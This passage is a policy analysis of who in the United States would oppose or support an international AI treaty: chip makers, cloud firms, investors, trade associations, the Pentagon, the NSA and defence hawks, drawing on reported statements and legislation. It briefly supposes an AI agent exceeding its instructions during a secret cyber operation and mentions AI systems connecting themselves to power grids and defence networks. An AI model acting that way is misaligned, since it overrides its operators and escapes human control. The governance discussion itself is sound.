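Congress could exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. In November, however, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A treaty backed by implementing legislation would solve the problem more thoroughly, because companies would be slowing down under a legal duty instead of a private agreement. The developers who most want to slow down together therefore have a legal reason to want ratification, but until it happens they have to be careful how they campaign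 for it.

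## What would chip makers, investors and trade associations have to lose?

AI developers would argue mostly about how a treaty was written, but their suppliers would object to compute limits simply because those limits would restrict what they sell. Nvidia has the most at stake because it designs most of the chips used to train frontier models.

### How a compute limit would reach Nvidia

A training limit does little unless governments can enforce it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how they could. Governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, check that nobody there used the chips for banned training, and track production so that new chips went only to monitored sites. A treaty could also cap chip sales directly, though Barnett's plan does not. Even without a cap, Nvidia would lose sales, because some customers buy chips for training runs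 that the treaty would forbid and others would have no monitored data centre to put them in.

The loss depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from training. Barnett would still let people run existing models (inference). Training a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a single copy takes a few. But a popular service runs many copies at once, so Nvidia would keep a large market unless governments stopped trusting the monitoring. Demand for new chips would disappear if states then turned to the last resort Barnett suggests, which is to disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off.

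Registration would give governments a list of Nvidia's customers, and location checks would show whether the chips had stayed with them. In the simplest check, a ping, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal travelled by optical fibre. This method can't locate a chip in a data centre with no internet connection, so a treaty would also need human inspectors.

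### What Nvidia has said and built

Nvidia's firmest public objection is to remote control of chips. In its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption scheme that kept a way in for the government and turned out to have basic flaws. This is a serious argument, since a secret that could disable every chip would be well worth stealing. It applies directly to the scheme Finke describes, in which treaty members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but much less to a chip that only reports its location. In the same statement, Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls.

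Nvidia has built software of that kind. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that the company confirmed it had a feature customers could choose to install that could indicate which country a chip was in. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of a bill to require such checks, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster has an obvious interest in the claim, but the software makes it believable. A treaty would have to make such checks compulsory, however, which Nvidia has not publicly accepted.

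### The export-control fights of 2025 and 2026

Congress has considered four measures on chips and chip-making equipment as part of its annual defence bill. None would limit training in the United States, so they are better evidence of Nvidia's lobbying power than of its attitude to a treaty. The Chip Security Act most resembles a treaty provision.

| Measure | Main requirement | Position on 9 December 2026 |
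|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chip makers offer controlled chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other arms-embargoed countries | The Senate passed it in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters verify that AI chips have not been diverted | In the House's final defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the House's final defence bill, not yet law |
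| Match Act | The United States presses allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China | In the House's final defence bill, not yet law |

The GAIN AI Act would have favoured American buyers, and the chip makers strongly opposed it. Neuffer (2025), writing to congressional leaders as head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called compliance impossible in practice because an exporter would have had to certify that no American customer wanted the chips. Any American, he said, could have held up a sale indefinitely by showing interest. Neuffer also objected that applicants would have to publish information about prices and customers. The same objection would apply to a treaty's chip registry if its records were public. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia argued there was no evidence that American buyers were failing to get chips on time.

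Fortune (2025) reported that on 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump and then Republican senators behind closed doors. Within days, Congress had left the measure out of the defence bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia.

Nvidia had a great deal of help in opposing the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was already urging Republican senators to drop it in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). White House officials were still lobbying against it in late November, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). The House had never included it in its version of the defence bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make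 it* (2025), so supporters had to win over House negotiators. Nvidia may have helped shape the White House's view. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that its general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

The 2026 fight is a useful comparison because the industry was still opposed but the White House was no longer openly on its side. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to NBC News Clone's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. By July all three of that year's measures were in the Senate's draft of the defence bill, despite significant opposition from technology companies. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office,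 noted then that the administration had not publicly stated its views on them. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the provisions.

They did not get them removed. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. It attributed much of this progress to anger at Huang, whom senators had just questioned about the diversion of chips to China. Lawmakers were also looking into Huang's relationship with an executive whom US officials allege is a Chinese spy. The scandal surely helped, but it broke in November, so it cannot explain the committee's unanimous vote in March or the Senate draft in July.

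The measures got softer. The Senate's draft shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. The Chip Security Act of May 2025 would have required location verification within six months of becoming law. Huizenga's version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year and counts on-site audits and company attestations as acceptable checks. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches or hardware changes. It exempts chips inside the United States, and the department can waive the rules if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness.

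The record suggests that Nvidia and its allies won delays and milder terms, but the White House probably did more than they did to defeat the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia would not have that help against a treaty, because it would be lobbying against the president who had sent it to the Senate. But it would need to persuade only 34 senators to block it.

Nvidia might even want some treaties. Huizenga's text calls for the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips that carry security mechanisms. A treaty could offer the same exchange on a larger scale by letting Nvidia sell registered chips to monitored data centres in China. Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, would probably object to such a clause.

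The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) warned that tracking American chips would let Chinese makers advertise theirs as "tracking-free". This is one of the industry's better arguments against a law that binds only American companies, but it would have little force against a treaty that required Chinese makers to register their chips too.

### Cloud and data-centre companies

Cloud companies do not always side with chip makers. Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given it priority over Chinese buyers for chips, and Oninvest's *U.S. Congress won't crack down harder on Nvidia chip sales to China* described the measure's removal as a defeat for Microsoft and Amazon. A compute limit would put the cloud companies and Nvidia on the same side again, because the cloud companies have already spent money on computing capacity.

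Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect roughly $650 billion of capital spending that year, most of it connected with AI. Companies usually write off servers over five or six years, so a cluster bought in 2026 has to earn money into the 2030s. These four companies could absorb a bad investment. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has borrowed billions of dollars against those chips, and a treaty that lowered their value would worry its lenders as well as its shareholders. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres, and much of its expected business comes from a 2025 contract with OpenAI, reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years. If a treaty stopped OpenAI from training larger models, OpenAI might want less computing power, but Oracle would still owe the same debt.

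Owners could reduce their losses by switching training clusters to inference, but if they all switched at once, the price of inference would fall.

Cloud companies would also worry about the computing threshold falling over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. The threshold would have to fall just as fast to hold capability constant. After two years it would be 9 times lower on the slowest estimate and 3,600 times lower on the fastest. Barnett would restrict some AI research to slow this down. Even so, the size of cluster that owners could keep outside the monitored sites would probably have to fall too, so a company with a modest cluster could become subject to rules that did not apply when it bought the chips. Cloud companies would therefore have good reason to lobby for a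 fixed threshold, even though that would gradually make the treaty useless.

### Andreessen Horowitz and other venture investors

A treaty would hurt venture investors mainly through the start-ups they have backed, because they own few data centres. A venture fund normally has about ten years to return its investors' money, so a freeze of even three years could ruin a fund that had bet on AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian firm with stakes in OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and many smaller AI companies, has been the most outspoken of these investors and has helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future.

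The firm wants governments to regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed. Prosecutors would still charge people who commit fraud with AI, but nobody would need permission to train a model. This position conflicts with three of the four treaty designs, since a prohibition, a compute limit and compulsory testing all regulate development. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, argued in the 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can. He thought the largest AI companies were using fear of AI to win protection from competitors, and that the greatest danger was China dominating the technology. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, says that slowing AI down will cause deaths.

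Andreessen also has a more personal reason for distrust. He says Biden administration officials told him in 2024 that there was no point in funding AI start-ups, because the government intended to work closely with two or three large companies. Even if his memory of the meeting is inexact, a treaty that registered chips and let officials delay models would look to him like the same plan.

The firm does accept some rules. The federal framework it proposed in December 2025 included transparency requirements for model developers and measures against catastrophic cyber and national-security risks. It could probably accept an agreement that required notice of incidents. It does not speak for every venture investor, since some others profited greatly from investing in Anthropic, which wants mandatory tests.

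### Developers of open-weight models

A treaty would create a problem for developers of open-weight models, the downloadable kind Meta became known for, that careful drafting could not fully remove. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once people have copied them, no government can confirm that every copy is gone. Before release, testers would have to consider what users might turn such a model into as well as what it does when it leaves the developer, so some models that would pass as a supervised service would fail as a download.

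California had a smaller version of this argument over SB 1047. The bill's first drafts required developers to be able to shut down their models, which the developer of an open model could not do for other people's copies. Legislators limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but open-source advocates still opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill would harm academic research and open-source development. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. The investment does not discredit her argument, but it shows how closely the investors and the defenders of open models overlap.

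Their main objection is that a ban on open release would leave a few companies in control of the technology and prevent outside researchers from examining it. They add that Chinese developers publish many of the best open models and would take over the market if American developers held back. A treaty that also bound China would address the second objection but not the first.

The threshold would determine how many of these developers the treaty affected. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than Bilge's draft would permit anyone. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, which is well below the European Union's line for systemic risk but some thirty times Bilge's limit for private developers. Most university groups and small companies could ignore a treaty with a threshold of 10^26, but hardly any serious developer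 could ignore one with the 10^21 threshold proposed by Miotti and Wasil. Nvidia would have a reason to join the open-weight side here too, since it publishes open models and sells chips to the people who run them.

### The trade associations

The evidence on the main trade associations comes from fights over domestic rules and from their reaction to European ones.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has the narrowest interest and the clearest record. It opposed the GAIN AI Act, and it said in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. A compute-limit treaty would require much more than the Chip Security Act, so the association would almost certainly oppose one.

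The Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet represent larger groups of technology companies. Both opposed SB 1047, and in July 2025 both joined the semiconductor association and four other groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act. They said that nobody had tested location checks on tens of millions of chips, and that many data centres have intermittent internet access or none. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, to study the question first. The technical points are fair, and a treaty would have to address them. But requesting a study is also an easy way to oppose a rule, because the study can take years. The European branch of the Computer and Communications Industry Association similarly asked the European Union in June 2025 to pause the introduction of the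 AI Act.

NetChoice, an association of internet companies, is more hostile to regulation in principle. It attacked Biden's 2023 order on AI as red tape that would keep new competitors out, even though the order required little more than reports from developers of the largest models. It would therefore be very unlikely to accept inspectors.

The position of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, is harder to predict. Its own commission concluded in 2023 that AI needed regulation in proportion to its risks, but in 2025 the Chamber supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Most of its members buy AI rather than build it. They might like a treaty that required testing if it made the products they buy more reliable, and they would lose little from a cap that applied only to the largest training runs. But the technology companies among its members would care much more,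 and the members who care most about a technical subject usually get their way in a business lobby.

### Why a company lets an association speak

Nvidia's part in the chip-tracking fight shows how a trade association can make an argument that a member company can't credibly make itself. Nvidia could hardly call location checks infeasible when it had built software to do them, and if Foster is right, it was privately saying the opposite. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them potentially infeasible, so Nvidia benefited from the argument without having to defend it to customers or senators. CBS News reports that Teter, a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct its lobbying as part of an effort that cost nearly $10.5 million.

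Lobbying through a trade association works only if the members roughly agree. The semiconductor association could oppose the GAIN AI Act because its members sell chips, but an association with both Nvidia and Microsoft on its board would have found that harder. TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would probably disagree about a testing treaty, so TechNet might keep its position vague or say nothing. The associations would oppose a compute limit most strongly, because nearly every large member would lose something. If an association stayed silent during a treaty fight, that would suggest that some important members wanted the treaty.

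### Who could gain

Some companies would make money from verification. In June 2026 six of them wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act, and the NBC News Clone story named GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis among the signatories and likely beneficiaries. GeoComply already checks customers' locations for streaming and betting companies. The six argued that buyers who could prove their chips' location would get faster export approvals and larger deals. They have a financial interest in the bill, but their argument counters the claim that tracking can only hurt sales. A treaty would give them a far larger market than the bill, because it would cover chips in every member country.

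Established companies could gain too. If owners had to move their chips into monitored data centres, many small owners would end up renting space from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A cap on new chips would make existing ones more valuable, at least for uses that remained legal. Nvidia could adapt its location software to a treaty's requirements sooner than a new chip maker could write its own. American chemical makers supported the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly for commercial reasons. Chip and cloud companies would be more likely to support an AI treaty if it left most of their sales alone, but a compute limit strict enough to satisfy Barnett probably would not.

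## What would the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and defence hawks object to?

The armed forces buy AI rather than sell it, so they would judge a treaty by its effect on their capabilities. Defense Department officials have spent 2026 arguing against slowing AI down, but they have said very little about a treaty that would slow China down too. Their likely position on such a treaty is mostly inferred from their statements about slowdowns, contracts and autonomous weapons.

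### What Pentagon officials have said

On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a system does what people intend). He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Further projects are in a classified annex.

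Hegseth's memorandum conflicts most clearly with a treaty that requires testing. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that slow the adoption of new systems, and he created a board that meets monthly to waive such requirements. The board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it could not waive a law that Congress passed to implement a treaty. The Pentagon would therefore have a strong reason to oppose that law or seek an exemption. The 30-day rule is less of a problem because the 30 days begin at public release, so a treaty that delayed a release would not break it. The Pentagon would still object, though, if Chinese forces could use newer models in the meantime.

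When the heads of the leading AI companies backed a slowdown in September, the Pentagon's top AI officer replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Politico quoted Air Force Secretary Troy Meink as calling AI a race the United States cannot lose (Népszava, 2026, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*). The Pentagon's chief information officer under Biden, John Sherman, also rejected a pause in May 2023, answering "No" to the idea of "taking a knee for six months" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

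An official could sincerely oppose a one-sided slowdown and still support a verified mutual treaty, since verification is meant to stop one side from slowing down alone. But an official who thinks verification can never work would regard every treaty as unilateral disarmament, and the September remark is consistent with either view. These officials also work for a president who opposes strong regulation. A president who sent a treaty to the Senate would expect the department to defend it, so the statements are better evidence of what the Pentagon prefers than of what its leaders would say at a ratification hearing.

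Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, has said the most. In September he dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 (The Next Web, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). But he does not oppose government control of AI companies. In June he called the weaponisation of AI models concerning and said companies had a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). He later threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*).

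Michael also holds that no private company should dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). Together, his statements suggest that he wants Washington to have power over frontier AI, with no outside control over how it uses the technology. He might accept a testing treaty enforced entirely by an American institute, but he would almost certainly reject one that gave a foreign government or an international body a say over military systems.

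### Secrecy, supply and weapons

Inspections would worry the Pentagon because the companies that run commercial data centres also do classified work. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shares of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which covers work classified up to top secret. Even an inspector who only counted chips at a classified site would learn how much computing power the military had there and where its electricity came from, which an enemy would want to know in a war. Remote location checks could not replace inspections, because many classified networks are offline.

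Test results could also disclose too much. If evaluators found that a new model could discover unknown flaws in a common operating system, every government that saw the result would learn that such flaws existed, and an intelligence agency secretly exploiting one might lose its access. An incident-notice agreement raises a milder version of the same problem. If an AI agent exceeded its instructions during a secret cyber operation, warning Beijing might reveal the operation.

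The Pentagon also depends on models it does not make. According to Michael, only 80,000 of its people were using AI in December 2025, when it introduced GenAI.mil, an internal platform that offers staff commercial models. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that 1.5 million of the department's roughly 3.5 million people were using the platform by June 2026, and Graham reported more than two million users in a single week in September. Many of them presumably use it for office work, but Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that publicly released frontier models underpin Pentagon systems more generally. A cap on commercial training would therefore slow the military's progress even if the treaty never mentioned the armed forces.

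A treaty could also restrict cyber and autonomous weapons by changing what is legal. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services, which prevents suppliers from forbidding lawful uses. But if Congress implemented a treaty that banned, for example, AI systems from launching cyberattacks without human approval, the law would impose the kind of restriction the Pentagon has been trying to remove from its contracts.

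### The dispute over Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over two such restrictions. Anthropic's agreement with the Biden administration barred the military from using the company's models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration kept both terms when it expanded the contract in the summer of 2025, according to a former Trump official interviewed in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*. Michael took over the AI portfolio that August. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he read the old contracts and concluded that the Biden officials who signed them had been careless.

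After the talks failed, President Trump directed federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology (CNAS, *The Pentagon and Anthropic*, 2026). By June he was saying that Anthropic had behaved responsibly and was no longer a security threat (Burg, *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat*, 2026). The Air Force nevertheless told contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month told them to disregard the order for now.

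The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect government networks, wanted to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the government's ban. Its senior officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, report that the NSA was still allowed to use the model, and that critical tests of its ability to break into well-protected foreign networks were under way. A recently departed senior official told them that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". This official was describing the government's own ban, but the Pentagon's AI officer later used the same phrase to argue against a slowdown.

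In September, Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to The Next Web. If that total includes the NSA's work, the agency has lost a tool that its officials had defended weeks earlier.

The dispute suggests that the security agencies would oppose different parts of a treaty. The Pentagon's leaders fought hardest over who decides how the military uses a model, so they would probably fight hardest over limits on use. The NSA cared more about having the best model, so a delay to new models would hurt it more. But the NSA also has to defend American networks. Sanger and colleagues report concern that China may be months away from models like Mythos, which would make Chinese hackers more dangerous. A treaty that reliably slowed the development of such models would help the NSA defend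 those networks, though it would also constrain the NSA's own hackers.

Intelligence agencies could also gain from inspections, which would let them see inside Chinese data centres that they now study from a distance. They would probably do much of the compliance checking too. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that it would "not be misplaced" to compare AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". That comparison could support arms control or getting the weapons first, and his remark does not show which he would prefer.

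The agencies already accept some testing before release. In August the administration told the largest developers that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems, including the networks that control nuclear weapons. The reviews exempt open models, many of them Chinese, and one executive briefed on the policy told Sanger and colleagues that the exemption made no sense. A testing treaty could close that gap by requiring China to test its developers' models. This is perhaps the best argument for persuading a security official who dislikes treaties to support one.

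### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Science Diplomat reported that the United States and Russia both resisted binding international rules for military AI in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. A year before the Geneva agreement, the United States joined Russia and a few other states in voting against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

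This is better evidence than most official statements about slowdowns, because American diplomats were negotiating over a mandate and tried to keep the result nonbinding. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the decision and did not. The subject is also narrower than frontier AI. A drone that chooses its own targets may run on a model far below any training threshold in the published drafts, and a government could refuse rules on drones while accepting tests for the largest models. The day before the decision, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the loose understanding with China about human involvement in military AI, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The administration seems more comfortable with general promises to one rival than with binding rules for everyone.

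### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, has long opposed a pause. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that giving up America's early advantage in AI would be unwise. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in the New York Times that summer that the United States must build AI weapons because its adversaries will. But in the same essay he called for technical and regulatory barriers to stop AI systems from connecting themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. A testing treaty could include such barriers, so Karp's published views are compatible with some safety rules, though not with a prohibition.

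Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, has attacked international rules more directly. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, he said that America's adversaries were running a campaign at the United Nations to trick Western countries into keeping AI out of their weapons. He argues that smarter weapons can be better at telling military targets from civilians, and often asks what is moral about a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank.

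Neither Palantir nor Anduril has taken a public position on a frontier AI treaty, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Palantir's software relies on other companies' large models, so a compute limit would slow its improvement. The software inside a drone needs far less computing power, so Anduril could probably accept a cap on the largest training runs but would fight any clause on autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to frontier training might therefore face less opposition from weapons makers than from cloud companies.

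### Defence hawks in Congress

Senators of both parties have endorsed the goal of American dominance in AI. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 490* (2025), which Democrat Chris Coons introduced with Republican Tom Cotton and two others, calls for the United States to achieve and maintain it. Roll Call quotes the resolution's claim that preserving dominance will give the country "an advantage in military capabilities", as well as in its economy, science and influence abroad. Coons says in *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), published by his office, that prosperity and safety depend on winning the AI race.

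BillTrack50 lists six sponsors of the resolution, three from each party. They include Roger Wicker and Cotton, who chair the Armed Services and Intelligence committees in the Congress that ends in January, and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations. The last recorded action was the resolution's referral to Foreign Relations, which would also receive a treaty.

The resolution creates no legal duties, and senators risk little by signing such texts. It deals mostly with keeping advanced chips from China, as Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) shows, and the passages its sponsors promoted do not mention a treaty. A sponsor could vote for a testing treaty that left American companies ahead, but would find it awkward to support a cap that let China catch up. A deal that relaxed chip controls in return for Chinese compliance would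 be even harder to support. Before the May summit in Beijing, Coons argued against giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, Axios reported.

In a letter to five senior officials, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, calls an AI arms control "grand bargain" with China naive (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He argues that the Chinese Communist Party has long broken its commitments and that compliance would be harder to monitor than under nuclear treaties, which adversaries often violated anyway. He also wants the United States to be first to build AI that surpasses people at AI research, the kind of progress Amodei wants the law to slow down.

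Banks writes that it is unresolved whether people can keep powerful AI under control, and he asks whether the government should require companies to share test results and report incidents. He also suggests that it is worth asking China to adopt a policy if the United States would want that policy for its own security even knowing that China might cheat.

An incident-notice agreement could pass this test if it revealed little about American systems, and safety testing could pass if Congress wanted the tests at home anyway. A compute limit or a prohibition would fail, because few senators would restrict American training while expecting China to ignore its own restrictions. The test excludes any restraint that is worth accepting only if the other side accepts it too, and most arms control consists of such restraints. Banks's letter is therefore strong evidence that he would vote against a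 compute limit or a prohibition, but weak evidence about how he would vote on the other two designs.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a harder line in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party let its own companies ignore it. They also think counting and capping works for missiles but cannot work for AI, because one model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and cloud access, without asking for Chinese cooperation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), who held senior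 posts on China and technology in both Trump administrations, also presents export controls as a way to preserve the American lead.

Hawks and some officials disagree about what China's weaker position implies. Bessent told CNBC in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants arms control because it is behind, but they conclude that it aims to slow the United States while catching up. Semafor found that the debate over talking to China about AI did not follow party lines, so a treaty's supporters could not count on every Democrat.

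These hawks and Nvidia could both oppose a compute limit, even though the hawks want fewer chips sold to China and Nvidia wants to sell more. An amendment that allowed more chip sales to China might weaken Nvidia's opposition, but it would strengthen the hawks'.

### Security officials who favour limits

Some prominent former officials disagree with the hawks. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. That is close to a prohibition treaty, though the statement did not specify one. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defence, argued for AI arms control with China in *Foreign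 Affairs* in 2023.

Others favour narrower limits. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called Anthropic's two restrictions reasonable and said that language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told Sanger and colleagues that China will not engage on nuclear arms control but seems more interested in talking about AI, though that is not an endorsement of a treaty. In Congress, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has said that AI that hacks websites and damages systems is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. According to Népszava, he also complained that the Pentagon is good at assessing risks but has so far avoided responsibility for this one.

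Most of the support comes from people who have left government. People still in government may be less supportive, but serving officers rarely contradict the president's policy in public, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree with it. Senators could ask them at a hearing, since senior officers promise at confirmation to give Congress their personal views when asked. Testimony from the Joint Chiefs could give hesitant senators a reason to vote either way, as in earlier fights over nuclear treaties.

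### What a military exemption would change

The simplest way to reduce this opposition would be to exempt the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. The exemption could take several forms, and the table gives a forecast for three of them.

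| Exemption | Likely effect on the opposition | Cost to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| All military and intelligence systems | The Pentagon, the NSA and weapons makers lose most of their direct objections, but most hawks stay opposed | Either side could train a frontier model in an exempt data centre |
| Military uses, but not large training runs | Objections about weapons and secret operations fade, but the Pentagon still dislikes a cap | No limits on weapons, though the cap still covers everyone |
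| Classified sites report their chips but admit no inspectors | Objections about secrecy ease | Each side must trust the other's figures or check them from outside |

A full exemption would do the most damage to a compute limit. One large military data centre on each side could hold enough chips to train a frontier model, which would defeat the cap. American officials would suspect the Chinese army of hosting civilian developers there, and Chinese officials would have similar suspicions about the American cloud companies. The exemption would also strengthen the hawks' main argument. Dodge and Hochberg warn that China would cheat, but with a full exemption China could do much of what they fear without breaking the treaty.

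The Pentagon might gain less than it expected from a military exemption, because it buys most of its models from companies whose commercial training would still be capped. To get better models, it would have to train its own or pay a developer to train them under a military contract. Developers would then compete for those contracts partly to escape the treaty.

Exempting military uses of AI but not the training of models would weaken the treaty less. The armed forces could use any permitted model for any lawful purpose, while large training runs would count towards the limit wherever they took place. This would probably satisfy Anduril, and perhaps the officials who fought Anthropic over its contract. It would not satisfy anyone who wants American forces to have better models than the treaty allows, as the Pentagon's current leaders seem to, judging by Hegseth's memorandum. A treaty that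 required testing could work with a wider exemption than one that limited compute, because testing commercial models would still reduce the risk from those models even if neither army submitted its own.

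## How strong is the case against a treaty?

Companies, officials and defence hawks have their own reasons to oppose a treaty, but their arguments may still be right. Two policy researchers, McBride and Thierer, give the fullest statement of those arguments in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025). They argue that talking to other governments about AI safety is wise but that the United States would be foolish to accept binding limits. They make four of the five main arguments: rivals would cheat, limits would give away the American lead, an international body would interfere with American law and speech, and nobody agrees on what safe AI is. The fifth, that rules would entrench the largest firms, comes mainly from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar.

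The table shows how strong each argument is against each design. Only the arguments about cheating and unsettled science apply to all four designs. Neither matters much for an incident-notice agreement, because a government that hid an accident would gain no head start.

| Argument | Incident-notice agreement | Testing treaty | Compute-limit treaty | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would cheat | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
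| The United States would lose its lead | None | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Foreigners would override American law and speech | None | Weak | Strong if it restricts research | Strong if it restricts research |
| Rules would entrench the largest firms | None | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
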